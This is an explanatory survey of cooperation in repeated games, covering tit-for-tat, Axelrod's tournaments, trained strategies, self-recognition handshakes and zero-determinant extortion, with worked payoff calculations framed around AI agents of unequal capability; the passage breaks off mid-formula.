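# Cooperation and the evolution of strategies among AI agents of unequal capability in repeated games

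## Repeated games, strategies and how they spread

A repeated game models parties who face the same decision many times and can react to what the others did before. Researchers have used such games since the 1950s to study how cooperation can survive among parties who each pursue their own payoff. The models apply equally to AI agents, which may meet repeatedly and differ greatly in what they can remember and work out. If people or other agents copy the strategies that earn high payoffs, some strategies spread and others disappear. Whether the more capable agents come out ahead depends on the strategies each agent can use and on how success is defined.

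The prisoner's dilemma, the best-known game of this kind, goes back to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who asked colleagues at the RAND Corporation to play several rounds of it. Theory predicted steady defection, but the players seemed to grow more cooperative over time. In *Partners and rivals in direct reciprocity*, Hilbe, Chatterjee and Nowak (2018) recount the mathematician John Nash's reply that the players had faced a repeated prisoner's dilemma, which is a different game from the one-shot version.

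### The games and their payoffs

A prisoner's dilemma is a two-player game in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Its usual payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0. In the donation game, a simpler version, a player who cooperates loses c and gives the partner a larger benefit b.

| Player's move | Partner's move | Prisoner's dilemma | Donation game | Donation game, b = 3, c = 1 |
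|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 | b − c | 2 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 0 | −c | −1 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 5 | b | 3 |
| Defect | Defect | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In a single round, defection gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does. Against a cooperator it brings 5 instead of 3, and against a defector 1 instead of 0. In the donation game, defecting always saves exactly c. LaPorte, Hilbe and Nowak (2023), in *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game*, point out that payoffs over many rounds therefore depend only on how often each player cooperates, not on when.

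If another round follows each round with probability δ, a pair meets 1/(1 − δ) times on average. A player using tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move. Two tit-for-tat players in the donation game cooperate throughout and earn (b − c)/(1 − δ) each. A constant defector who meets a tit-for-tat player earns b in the first round and nothing afterwards. Tit-for-tat therefore earns more than constant defection against a tit-for-tat player if (b − c)/(1 − δ) > b, which simplifies to δ > c/b. *Direct reciprocity on graphs* (Ohtsuki and Nowak, 2007) gives this as the condition under which reciprocators withstand defectors. For the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the corresponding rule in *Transforming the Dilemma* (Taylor and Nowak, 2007) gives a threshold of δ = 1/2.

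Repetition makes cooperation possible but not inevitable, because constant defection remains a best reply to constant defection however long the game lasts. By the folk theorem, when future rounds are likely enough, any feasible average payoff can arise in equilibrium, provided each player gets at least what mutual defection would bring. Rational play alone does not determine which of these outcomes occurs, so there is good reason to ask how strategies spread.

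### Strategies as lists of probabilities

A strategy is a rule for choosing the next move based on the history of play. An agent's strategy space is the set of strategies it can use or discover. Three such spaces recur in the literature, and *Direct reciprocity between individuals that use different strategy spaces* (Schmid, Hilbe and colleagues, 2022) orders them by how much a player must remember.

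An unconditional strategy cooperates with a fixed probability, whatever happened before. Always cooperating and always defecting are the two extremes. A reactive strategy has two probabilities of cooperating, one for after the partner cooperated and one for after the partner defected. Tit-for-tat is (1, 0). Generous tit-for-tat replaces the zero with a chance of forgiving a defection, which Schmid and colleagues set at 1 − c/b, or two-thirds when b = 3 and c = 1.

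A memory-one strategy depends on both players' moves in the last round, so it has four probabilities of cooperating, p = (p_CC, p_CD, p_DC, p_DD), where the first letter is the player's own move and the second is the partner's. Win-stay lose-shift, (1, 0, 0, 1), cooperates if both players made the same move last round and defects otherwise. No reactive strategy can reproduce it, because its response to a partner's defection depends on the player's own last move.

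Each space contains the one before. A memory-one strategy with p_CC = p_DC and p_CD = p_DD does not depend on the player's own last move, so it is reactive, and if all four numbers are equal it is unconditional. A player with a larger space can therefore use every strategy available to a player with a smaller one. The spaces grow very fast with memory length. Murase and Baek (2020), in *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity*, count 16 deterministic strategies with a memory of one round, 65,536 with two, and about 1.84 × 10^19 with three. A player may not find a good strategy even if its space contains one.

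### From two strategies to two payoffs

When two memory-one players meet, each round ends in one of four states: CC, CD, DC or DD, with the first player's move written first. Each state determines the probabilities of the next, so the game is a four-state Markov chain. Suppose the players use strategies p and q and the last round was CD. The first player cooperates with probability p_CD. For the second player the same round was DC, so they cooperate with probability q_DC. If the two choose independently, the chance of moving to CC is p_CD × q_DC and the chance of staying in CD is p_CD × (1 − q_DC). The same method gives the rest of the sixteen transition probabilities.

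Over a long game the chain settles into fixed shares of time in each state, v_CC, v_CD, v_DC and v_DD. These are the shares that one further application of the transition probabilities leaves unchanged. The first player's average payoff per round in the donation game is then

(b − c) v_CC − c v_CD + b v_DC.

When a win-stay lose-shift player meets a constant defector, it tries cooperating after each round of mutual defection, gets exploited, and goes back to defecting. The pair therefore spends half its time in CD and half in DD. With b = 3 and c = 1, the defector averages 1.5 per round and the win-stay lose-shift player −0.5. Two win-stay lose-shift players average 2 each, so a defector who enters their population does worse than they do. This holds whenever b/2 < b − c, which simplifies to c < b/2. Schmid and colleagues cite the same bound as the condition under which win-stay lose-shift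 resists invasion by any other strategy.

The calculation also shows the effect of noise, meaning a small chance that a player makes the opposite of the intended move. After one slip, two tit-for-tat players alternate between CD and DC until another slip takes them to mutual cooperation or mutual defection. In the long run they spend a quarter of their time in each of the four states, however rare the slips are, and their average payoff drops from 2 to 1. Two win-stay lose-shift players recover quickly. After a slip their moves differ, so both defect once, and because their moves then match, both cooperate again. At a slip rate of 1 per cent, they still average about 1.94. Reactive strategies can also recover if they forgive. Two generous tit-for-tat players who cooperate after two-thirds of their partner's defections average about 1.97 at the same slip rate, so coping with noise does not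 by itself require the larger strategy space.

### When tit-for-tat can spread

A strategy invades a population if it starts rare and then spreads. Suppose that cooperating gives the other player b = 3 and takes c = 1 from the cooperator, and that another round follows with probability δ = 0.9, so a game lasts ten rounds on average. Two tit-for-tat players then earn an average of 20 each over the whole game. When a tit-for-tat player meets a constant defector, the tit-for-tat player loses 1 and the defector earns 3. Two defectors earn nothing.

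In a large population with a share x of tit-for-tat players and random pairing, the average payoffs are

tit-for-tat: 20x − (1 − x) = 21x − 1

constant defection: 3x.

Tit-for-tat earns more if 21x − 1 > 3x, that is, if x > 1/18, or about 5.6 per cent. This threshold is low because a reciprocator earns 20 points when it meets another reciprocator and loses only one point when it meets a defector. For general values the threshold is c(1 − δ)/(δ(b − c)), so longer games and a smaller c both lower it. The payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, again with ten rounds on average, give 1/17. A single tit-for-tat player in a very large population of defectors still falls below the threshold, because it has nobody to cooperate with.

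Replicator dynamics turns this comparison into a model of change. The share of each type grows in proportion to the gap between its own average payoff f and the average payoff f̄ of the whole population:

rate of change of x = x(f − f̄).

At x = 0.10, tit-for-tat players earn 1.1 and defectors 0.3, so tit-for-tat grows. At x = 0.05, tit-for-tat players earn 0.05 and defectors 0.15, so it shrinks. Strategies can spread without offspring, since Taylor and Nowak allow for cultural reproduction, in which others imitate successful individuals. Imitation is the natural way to interpret this growth among AI agents.

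### Small populations and chance

Replicator dynamics assumes a population so large that random effects average out. *Evolutionary Multiplayer Games* (2014) presents it as the deterministic limit of several random processes. The standard example is the Moran process, in which the population has a fixed size N. At each step, one member is chosen to be copied, with higher earners more likely to be chosen, and the copy replaces a member picked at random.

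 Sooner or later one type holds every place, and at that point it has reached fixation.

A type can reach fixation by chance alone, so showing that selection favours it requires a neutral baseline. If payoffs had no influence, every member of the population would be equally likely to become the ancestor of the whole future population. A type's chance of fixation would then equal its initial share, which is 1/N for a single newcomer in a population of N. Selection favours the newcomer if its chance of fixation is higher than 1/N.

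Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues, in *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*, calculate that chance for tit-for-tat among defectors. They set a player's fitness at 1 − s + s × payoff, where s is the selection strength, the extent to which payoffs rather than luck decide who gets copied. Write f_i and g_i for the fitness of tit-for-tat players and defectors when i members use tit-for-tat. A step down from i is then g_i/f_i times as likely as a step up, and the fixation probability of a single tit-for-tat player is

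ρ = 1 / (1 + g₁/f₁ + (g₁g₂)/(f₁f₂) + … ),

with the sum running up to the product of all N − 1 ratios.

With the payoffs of the worked example, a single tit-for-tat player among nine defectors earns −1, while the defectors average 1/3. If chance produces a second tit-for-tat player, the two earn 1.33 each and the defectors average 0.67. Under replicator dynamics, which leaves out chance, tit-for-tat could not overcome its initial disadvantage. With s = 0.01, the formula gives the single tit-for-tat player a fixation probability of 11.7 per cent, compared with 10 per cent under neutral drift. A single defector among nine tit-for-tat players has a fixation probability of 6.6 per cent. With s = 0.1, the probability is 18.3 per cent for the single tit-for-tat player and 0.4 per cent for the single defector.

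Nowak and colleagues show that, under weak selection in large populations, selection favours the replacement of defectors by tit-for-tat if the invasion threshold is below one-third (the one-third law). The threshold of 1/18 is well below that. Tit-for-tat does best in populations of intermediate size. In a very small group, helping a partner means helping a large part of the competition, and in a very large one, selection against rare reciprocators is too strong for chance to overcome.

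Other models replace copying and death with a comparison between two players. One player adopts the other's strategy with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βd)), where d is the other's payoff minus its own and β is the selection strength. *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation* (2006) uses this rule to cover the range from pure drift to strict imitation of the player with the higher payoff. When d is 0.1, the chance of switching is 52 per cent at β = 1, 73 per cent at β = 10 and almost 100 per cent at β = 100. A result that holds at one selection strength may therefore not hold at another.

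Which strategies spread also depends on how mutation produces new ones. In *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, García and Traulsen (2012) studied the eight deterministic strategies that specify a first move, a response to cooperation and a response to defection. They compared two mutation schemes with the same games and payoffs. When any strategy could mutate into any other, tit-for-tat was the most common over a wide range of selection strengths. When a mutation could change only one of the three instructions, constant defection overtook tit-for-tat at a much lower selection strength.

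### Winning, scoring and taking over

A tit-for-tat player never defects first, so it can match its partner's score but hardly ever exceed it. Yet, as Hilbe and colleagues note, tit-for-tat achieved the highest average score in the political scientist Robert Axelrod's first computer tournament without winning a single pairing. The numbers above show how that can happen. In a round robin of one constant defector and three tit-for-tat players, the defector beats each opponent by 3 to −1 but finishes last, with 9 points against 39 for each of the others.

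Whether a strategy scores well across many partners depends on who those partners are. If a single unconditional cooperator replaces two of the tit-for-tat players, the field has one defector, one tit-for-tat player and one cooperator. The defector then scores 30 points against the cooperator and 3 against the tit-for-tat player, and its total of 33 beats 19 for tit-for-tat and 10 for the cooperator.

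Taking over a population differs from scoring well against other types, because a type meets itself more often as it spreads. Suppose the same three types each make up a third of a large population. Matches within a type now count, so the average scores become 13 for tit-for-tat, 11 for constant defection and 10 for unconditional cooperation. Under replicator dynamics the defectors die out, although they won every match against another type and topped the score table. The change is due to each type's self payoff, which is what it earns against its own kind.

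Even a takeover may not last. Once the defectors are gone, tit-for-tat players and unconditional cooperators earn the same payoffs, and in a finite population their shares drift at random. If unconditional cooperators become common enough, defectors can return. Hilbe and colleagues describe long-run evolution in such games as a cycle of cooperative and uncooperative periods, so the useful measure of a strategy is often how much of the time it prevails.

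### What capability can mean

Memory is the easiest kind of capability to define because it determines which strategies an agent can use. It does not determine whether the agent will pick a good one.

Inference about the partner is the ability to work out a partner's strategy from its moves and adjust to it. Longer memory can help with this, but it is a separate ability. An unconditional cooperator and a tit-for-tat player behave identically as long as nobody defects, so an agent has to defect once to tell them apart. This is useful to know because, with b = 3 and c = 1, steady defection against an unconditional cooperator earns 3 per round, while cooperation earns only 2. But if the partner plays tit-for-tat, defecting once and then cooperating again earns 3 in the first round and −1 in the second, for a total of 2 instead of the 4 that continued cooperation would have earned.

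Skill at writing strategies is a trait of the author, the person or language model that writes a rule before play begins and then leaves it to run. A skilled author may write a very simple rule. Tit-for-tat succeeded in Axelrod's tournament as the shortest program entered, but that is not evidence that its author was unsophisticated.

General reasoning, the broadest sense of capability, is how well a system handles unfamiliar problems, and researchers usually measure it outside the game. A strong reasoner may better understand how cooperation benefits it over many rounds, or how to exploit a trusting partner. The payoffs don't determine whether it will cooperate or exploit.

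## Computer tournaments: do simple strategies beat clever ones?

The idea that simple strategies beat clever ones comes largely from two computer tournaments that Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. A program in such a tournament can be more capable than its rivals because it uses more of the history of play, or because more design and training went into it beforehand. Neither advantage seemed to help in Axelrod's tournaments, but later work with more programs suggests otherwise.

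### Axelrod's tournaments

Axelrod (1980) invited researchers who had studied the prisoner's dilemma to submit programs for the first tournament, described in *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. Fourteen did, and he added one that moved at random. Each program played 200 rounds against every other and against a copy of itself, with the game's usual payoffs. Two programs that always cooperate earn 600 points each in a match, and two that always defect earn 200 each. Axelrod ranked the programs by their total points over all fifteen matches.

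Tit-for-tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, came first with an average of 504 points. A program by Nicolaus Tideman and Paula Chieruzzi followed with 500, and the random player came last with 276. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) reprints the full scores; its first author is Amnon Rapoport, not Anatol. Tit-for-tat never outscored its partner in a match, but it answers every defection on the next move, so it never lost by more than 5 points.

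Joss, a version of tit-for-tat that occasionally defects unprovoked, outscored 12 of its 14 partners but finished twelfth. It beat tit-for-tat by 230 to 225, but retaliation left both programs with less than half of the 600 points each could have earned.

The top eight programs were all "nice", Axelrod's word for a program that is not the first to defect. The lowest of them averaged 472 points, while the best of the others averaged 401. Some elaborate entries did badly. Downing's program, which estimated how its partner reacted to its moves and chose its moves accordingly, averaged 391 and scored only 202 against its own copy.

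Axelrod published these results and then held a second tournament, open to readers of computer magazines as well as academics. Sixty-three programs competed, and entrants did not know how long the matches would last. Although every entrant could study how tit-for-tat had won, it won again. *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* (Glynatsi, Knight and Harper, 2024) condenses Axelrod's advice into four rules: do not try to earn more than your partner, do not defect first, answer both cooperation and defection in kind, and do not be too clever. Axelrod argued for simplicity partly because a partner can easily recognize a clear rule and learn that cooperating with it is worthwhile.

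### How the field of entrants decides the winner

In the first tournament, the ranking of the eight nice programs depended largely on their scores against two other programs, by Downing and Graaskamp. Axelrod called such programs kingmakers. Each pair plays separately, so it is easy to remove an entrant and add up the scores again.

| Program | All 15 entrants | Without Graaskamp | Without Downing | Without both |
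|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 7,568 | 6,971 | 6,971 | 6,374 |
| Tideman and Chieruzzi | 7,507 | 7,197 | 6,906 | 6,596 |
| Nydegger | 7,288 | 6,855 | 7,130 | 6,697 |

Tit-for-tat earned 597 points against Graaskamp's program, while Tideman and Chieruzzi's earned 310. Without Graaskamp's program, Tideman and Chieruzzi's would have won the tournament by 226 points. Rudy Nydegger's program earned only 158 against Downing's, and would have come first if Downing's had been left out. With both Graaskamp's and Downing's programs removed, Nydegger's would still have won, and tit-for-tat would have dropped to eighth of thirteen, behind every other nice program. Tit-for-tat won because it was the only nice program that scored well against both.

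The tournament format also affects which program wins. Rapoport and colleagues split the fifteen programs into three groups of five in every possible way and sent the group winners to a final. Tideman and Chieruzzi's program won 30 per cent of these 756,756 tournaments, and tit-for-tat won 11 per cent. The eight nice programs together won 99.7 per cent, so the first tournament is much better evidence for niceness than for tit-for-tat.

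Tit-for-tat's second victory was more robust. For *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (2025), Knight, Campbell and colleagues got the entries' surviving Fortran code running again and repeated the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won 63 per cent of the repetitions, and Otto Borufsen's program, third in the original ranking, won 31 per cent. The researchers then added newcomers from a pool of 209 other strategies. Tit-for-tat won 85 per cent of the tournaments with one newcomer, and between 61 and 75 per cent of those with two, three or four.

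This is partly because many entrants in the original field knew that tit-for-tat had won before and wrote programs that resembled it or cooperated well with it. On average, programs in the rerun cooperated 75 per cent of the time, which suited tit-for-tat. Borufsen's program is a more elaborate version of tit-for-tat that can escape mutual retaliation and checks every 25 rounds whether its partner seems random or hostile. These features were rarely needed in a cooperative field without errors, but with 1 per cent noise the program ranked above tit-for-tat. In a field of 272 strategies it was the best of the original entries, though it came only sixteenth overall.

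### Training strategies instead of designing them

Eleven of the fifteen strategies that ranked above Borufsen's were trained by computer. Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017) had developed them in *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* by fixing a general form for a strategy and using a search procedure to fill in the details.

The simplest form is a lookup table. The most successful one stores a move for each of the 2⁶ = 64 possible combinations of the partner's first two moves, the partner's last two moves and its own last two. A finite-state machine has a set of internal states, 16 in the largest version. Its current state and the partner's last move determine its next move and next state. A small neural network computes a move from 17 facts about the match, such as how often the partner has defected so far.

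For most of these forms, Harper and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm that starts with 40 variants of a strategy and plays each against more than 170 opponents. The ten variants with the highest average payoff survive, and mutation and recombination produce the rest of the next generation. By default, this runs for 500 generations. The finished strategy is a fixed rule and does not learn during play.

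Harper and colleagues then ran a tournament of 176 strategies with 200 rounds per match, and repeated it 50,000 times. Trained strategies took the first eleven places. The lookup table led with 2.96 points per round, while the best hand-designed strategy, DBS, earned 2.86. Tit-for-tat did not win a single repetition, but the best trained strategies resembled it in never defecting first and quickly learning to retaliate. None of the fifteen top scorers ever beat more than 60 of its 175 opponents, whereas constant defection beat about 162 and did not come close to the top in points. Extortionate strategies, which aim to keep the partner's payoff below their own, also beat many opponents without scoring near the top.

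Memory explains only part of the trained strategies' lead. One of them, the memory-one strategy (1, 0.52, 0, 0.12), averaged 2.90, more than any hand-designed strategy, including several that used the whole history of play. A thorough search of a small strategy space therefore beat human design in a larger one. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning framework for exploring dominant strategies* likewise reports that a trained reciprocating strategy with only two rounds of memory outscored nearly all the strategies it was compared with.

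With 5 per cent noise, the ranking changed. DBS, which analyses its partner's behaviour and allows for accidental moves, came first with 2.57 points per round. Two strategies that Harper and colleagues had trained under noise followed with 2.53 and 2.52, and the lookup table fell out of the top fifteen. A table that covers only the opening and the last two rounds does not reliably distinguish accidents from deliberate probes, retaliation and apologies. With the same settings, DBS did not win at 1 per cent noise, so its advantage was limited to some noise levels.

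These results show how much preparation helps when the opponents are known in advance. The trained strategies played many of the opponents they had trained against, an advantage Axelrod's entrants did not have. The results refute the claim that complicated strategies must fail, but they don't show that the trained strategies would do well against unfamiliar opponents.

### Which of Axelrod's rules survive

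To find out what successful strategies have in common against many different sets of opponents, Glynatsi and colleagues drew 11,400 random selections of 3 to 195 strategies from a library of 195. The strategies in each selection played four tournaments: one of fixed length, one with noise, one in which each round could be the last, and one with both noise and a random ending. This gave 45,600 tournaments in total. Of the last three types, the main analysis includes only tournaments with noise and ending probabilities of at most 0.1, which leaves 1,150 with noise, 1,134 with a random ending and 117 with both. The researchers measured a strategy's success by its median rank, on a scale from 0 for first place to 1 for last.

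No strategy did best in every type of tournament. A trained hidden Markov model, a finite-state machine with random transitions, led the standard tournaments with a median rank of 0.007. DBS led the noisy tournaments, and a trained finite-state machine led those with a random ending. Both had a median rank of 0, so each won at least half of the tournaments it entered of that type. *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance* (Glynatsi and Knight, 2020), an earlier draft of the study, reports a median rank of 0.34 for tit-for-tat in standard tournaments, meaning that about a third of the field typically finished above it.

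Two of Axelrod's four rules still hold, with qualifications. Niceness helps when there is no noise or when games are long. Reciprocity also helps, but a strategy should punish readily in short matches and forgive more under noise. Glynatsi and colleagues reverse the other two rules, finding that a little envy helps and that it is fine to be clever. They also add a new rule, to adapt to the field, because strategies did best when they cooperated about as often as the field as a whole.

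A longer memory does not guarantee success. In the standard tournaments of the earlier draft, a strategy's score had a correlation of only about 0.10 with its memory, measured as a share of the match length, and 0.50 with how reliably it cooperated after mutual cooperation. Strategies that cooperated more often after mutual defection tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.40). The library contains the strategies researchers happened to write, so these figures do not isolate the effect of memory, but they are consistent with the good result of the trained memory-one strategy.

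### Recognising one's own kind

A strategy that spreads through a population meets copies of itself more and more often, so it can benefit from recognising them. Recognition can even decide a tournament if the rules allow several entries per team. Glynatsi and Knight describe a 2004 tournament with 233 entries, 60 of them from a Southampton University team. The team's programs recognised one another and colluded to raise one program's score, and three of them took the top three places.

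The same ability can emerge from training. In *Evolution Reinforces Cooperation with the Emergence of Self-Recognition Mechanisms*, Knight, Harper and colleagues (2017) paired 164 strategies from the library in Moran processes, with populations of 2 to 14. They measured how often a single newcomer took over and how often a population resisted one. The best invader in populations of 14 was a finite-state machine that had been trained to score well in tournaments. Starting from a single copy, it took over 21 per cent of the time on average, about three times the neutral chance of 1/14.

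Other strategies were better at resisting invasion. Knight and colleagues trained three more finite-state machines, this time to maximise their chance of taking over the whole population when they started as half of it. Two of the three developed, without being programmed to, a handshake, which is an opening sequence that copies of the same strategy recognise. One machine cooperates twice, defects once and then keeps cooperating only if its partner has made the same three moves.

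In a 200-round match, two copies that play the handshake earn 598 points each instead of 600. A different strategy that fails the handshake and ends up in mutual defection earns only about 200. A lone newcomer to a population that uses the handshake therefore earns far less than the residents, even if it would have cooperated with them. In populations of 14, this machine resisted a single newcomer 99.7 per cent of the time on average, compared with 92.9 per cent under neutral drift. Only the Collective Strategy, a hand-designed rule with its own handshake, did better.

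The same handshake hurts a strategy when it is rare. The machine then has few copies to recognise it, and its early defection loses it partners that would have cooperated. It ranked only 46th as an invader in populations of 14. The best invaders at that size did not defect first, so they could earn well from many kinds of residents.

Population size also matters because it determines how often a strategy meets itself. Constant defection ranked second in populations of two, where no player meets its own kind until the contest is over, but 101st as an invader in populations of 14. Longer memory was more useful here than one would expect from the tournament correlations, since no memory-one strategy reached the top five in populations larger than three. A handshake, for example, requires a player to remember how the match began.

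Knight and colleagues ran these contests without noise and with only two strategies at a time. They expect handshakes to become less reliable when noise can change a move, because a single error in the opening could prevent two copies of a strategy from recognizing each other.

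## Extortion: strategies that win the match and lose the population

In the large computer tournaments, extortionate strategies beat many opponents without scoring near the top. The computer scientist William Press and the physicist Freeman Dyson had discovered these strategies only a few years earlier. In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (2012), they proved that a player who remembers only one round can force a fixed relation between its own payoff and its partner's, whatever the partner does, and that a longer memory does not help the partner escape. Both results are about a match between two players, and much of the later work is about how far they hold in a population.

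### How one player can fix the relation between two payoffs

Call the players X and Y, and write s_X and s_Y for their average payoffs per round in a long game. The relation has the form

α s_X + β s_Y + γ = 0.

X chooses the constants α, β and γ, although only some choices work, because X's four probabilities of cooperating must lie between 0 and 1. An extortionate strategy enforces the version

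s_X − P = χ(s_Y − P),

where P is the payoff for mutual defection and χ, the extortion factor, is greater than 1. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 and χ = 3, X's surplus over the mutual-defection payoff of 1 is always three times Y's.

*The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2012) gives an elementary proof, which counts a cooperative move by X as 1 and a defection as 0. In a long game, X switches from cooperation to defection about as often as it switches back, so the average change in this number from one round to the next is zero. If X sets its probabilities of cooperating so that the expected change after every outcome is proportional to (X's payoff − 1) − 3 × (Y's payoff − 1), the average of this quantity must also be zero, which is the extortion relation.

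Press and Dyson's example uses 1/26 as the constant of proportionality.

| Last round (X, Y) | Payoffs (X, Y) | (X's payoff − 1) − 3 × (Y's payoff − 1) | Expected change | X's probability of cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 3, 3 | −4 | −4/26 | 1 − 4/26 = 11/13 |
| CD | 0, 5 | −13 | −13/26 | 1 − 13/26 = 1/2 |
| DC | 5, 0 | 7 | 7/26 | 0 + 7/26 = 7/26 |
| DD | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The argument holds however Y plays. Press and Dyson's own proof writes α s_X + β s_Y + γ as a fraction whose numerator is a determinant. X alone controls one column of that determinant, and if X makes it match another column, the determinant is zero. This is why they call such strategies "zero-determinant".

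If Y always cooperates, only CC and DC can occur. X moves from CC to DC with probability 2/13 and back with probability 7/26, so the pair spends 7/11 of its time in CC and 4/11 in DC. X then averages 3 × 7/11 + 5 × 4/11 = 41/11, or about 3.73, and Y averages 3 × 7/11 = 21/11, or about 1.91. Their surpluses over 1 are 30/11 and 10/11, as the relation requires. If two such extortioners meet, each surplus must be three times the other, which is possible only if both are zero. They earn 1 each, because neither ever cooperates again once both have defected.

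X can also use this method to fix Y's payoff at any value between 1 and 3, but it cannot fix its own. Tit-for-tat is the zero-determinant strategy with χ = 1, which makes the two payoffs equal.

### An extortioner against a partner that adapts

A partner that only seeks a higher payoff has good reason to give in. Against the extortioner with χ = 3, it earns 1 by always defecting and 1.91 by always cooperating. Press and Dyson simulated a partner that changed its strategy in small steps, each raising its own payoff, against an extortioner with χ = 5 that never changed. In all ten runs they show, the extortioner reached its maximum of 3.94, while the partner ended with 1.59. They did not prove that this always happens. For games in which future rounds count for less than present ones, *Adapting paths against zero-determinant strategies in repeated prisoner's dilemma games* (2021) derives conditions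 under which an adapting player ends up cooperating unconditionally.

As χ grows, the extortioner's best payoff approaches 13/3, but the partner's approaches 1, so the partner's incentive to cooperate disappears.

A partner that understands the extortion can also refuse, giving up its own small surplus in the hope that the extortioner will lower χ. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. But refusal helps only if the extortioner notices and can change its strategy, so a very simple program that follows a fixed rule can exploit a partner that is better at learning.

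### What the theorem about memory assumes

Suppose X remembers one round and Y remembers a thousand. Y cooperates with some long-run frequency after each of the four possible outcomes of a round, and these four frequencies define a memory-one strategy. Press and Dyson prove that if Y used this strategy instead of the original, both players would earn exactly the same long-run payoffs, because X cannot respond to patterns in older rounds. For example, if Y cooperates after 40 per cent of the rounds of mutual defection, Y can choose those rounds at random instead of by analysing the history without changing either player's long-run payoff.

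A longer memory therefore brings no payoff advantage against a fixed memory-one opponent. The proof assumes that the same two players repeat the same game indefinitely, that each chooses independently given what it remembers, and that X's strategy uses only the last round. Y may still need a longer memory to find its best memory-one strategy. Press and Dyson note that Y has to play or simulate the game for long enough to work out the memory-one equivalent of a longer-memory strategy.

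The theorem does not settle what happens when both sides adapt. If X revises its strategy in response to Y's play, X's moves also depend on older rounds, so X no longer fits the theorem's assumption. The memory-one strategy equivalent to a given long-memory strategy also varies with the opponent. A long-memory strategy can treat a cooperator and an extortioner differently, and there may be no single memory-one strategy that matches it against both.

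In a population, a type also meets itself, which adds a further problem. Adami and Hintze (2012) point out in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* that a long-memory strategy may recognise its own kind and treat it differently from others. The handshakes that Knight and colleagues observed are an example. When two such strategies meet, neither is a memory-one player, so the theorem does not cover their payoffs.

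### When extortion fails and when it helps cooperation

Adami and Hintze studied a zero-determinant strategy that, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, gives every partner 2 points per round. Against win-stay lose-shift, it earns 27/11 points per round, or about 2.45, while its partner earns 2. But two win-stay lose-shift players earn 3 each, and two zero-determinant players earn only 2 each. The zero-determinant strategy therefore earns less on average than win-stay lose-shift, whatever their shares of the population, even though it wins the matches between them. Under replicator dynamics, win-stay lose-shift drove it to extinction from every starting share. Simulations of 1,024 agents that each played eight others gave the same result.

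The same strategy failed in another way when Adami and Hintze let the cooperation probabilities mutate. It can outcompete a forgiving strategy called the general cooperator, because it earns 2.125 points against the general cooperator, which earns 2.11 against itself. But populations that began with the zero-determinant strategy evolved towards the general cooperator. Mutated zero-determinant strategies usually no longer enforce a relation between the players' scores, so the descendants lost the property that had made the original strong.

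Extortioners earn even less against each other, but Hilbe and colleagues found that they can help a population out of defection. The average payoffs per round show how this happens in the donation game with b = 3, c = 1 and an extortion factor of 3.

| Payoff to | Against an extortioner | Against a constant defector | Against win-stay lose-shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortioner | 0 | 0 | 0.92 |
| Constant defector | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
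| Win-stay lose-shift | 0.31 | −0.5 | 2 |

A win-stay lose-shift player loses 0.5 per round among defectors, so it has trouble becoming established. Extortioners earn the same as defectors when the two meet, and can replace them by chance. Once extortioners are common, a win-stay lose-shift player earns 0.31 per match against them and 2 against each other player of its own type. Hilbe and colleagues call extortioners catalysts because they make the transition from defection to win-stay lose-shift easier without being its end point. Tit-for-tat has the same effect.

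The newcomer must also outearn the extortioners, and whether it does depends on the population size, M. Each extortioner earns χ times the newcomer's surplus in their match, but it plays only one of its M − 1 matches against the newcomer and earns no surplus in the others. The newcomer therefore comes out ahead if M − 1 > χ. Hilbe and colleagues give the same condition for win-stay lose-shift, written as M > 1 + χ. For χ = 3, the population must have at least five members.

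Unconditional cooperators do not eliminate extortioners. With the same payoffs, an extortioner earns 2.4 against a cooperator, who earns 0.8. A large population of these two types settles at one-third extortioners, with both types averaging 1.6. A constant defector who enters this population averages 2, so defectors can invade even when extortioners have cooperators to exploit.

Hilbe and colleagues then let newcomers use any memory-one strategy. With their parameters, extortion did well only in populations of up to about ten. In a very small group, a player gains by lowering the payoffs of its few competitors, and in a population of two the winner of the match always has the higher payoff. Larger populations moved towards strategies resembling win-stay lose-shift and had higher average payoffs.

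Extortion does much better if the two players come from separate populations, because extortioners then never meet each other. Hilbe and colleagues modelled hosts and their symbionts, and varied how fast each side evolved. When both evolved at a similar pace, neither could extort the other. When the symbionts evolved faster, they gained at first, but later the hosts evolved to extort and the symbionts to cooperate. In one case the hosts ended with more than 90 per cent of the surplus. As in Press and Dyson's match, the side that adapted faster was at a disadvantage.

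### Why generous strategies succeed

A generous zero-determinant strategy takes the larger share of any loss relative to mutual cooperation, whereas an extortioner takes the larger share of any gain over mutual defection. With b = 3 and c = 1, one generous strategy always cooperates after its partner cooperates, and cooperates with probability 2/11 after its partner defects. Against a constant defector, it earns −0.18 per round while the defector earns 0.55. Mutual cooperation would earn each player 2, so the generous player's loss of 2.18 is one and a half times the defector's loss of 1.45.

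It loses the match, but in a population of its own kind it earns 2 in almost every other match, and the defector never earns more than 0.55. Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, worked out how generous such a strategy can afford to be. They call a strategy robust in a population of N if no single newcomer has more than the neutral chance, 1/N, of taking over. Under weak selection, a generous zero-determinant strategy is robust if its loss is at most

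(2N − 1)/(N + 1)

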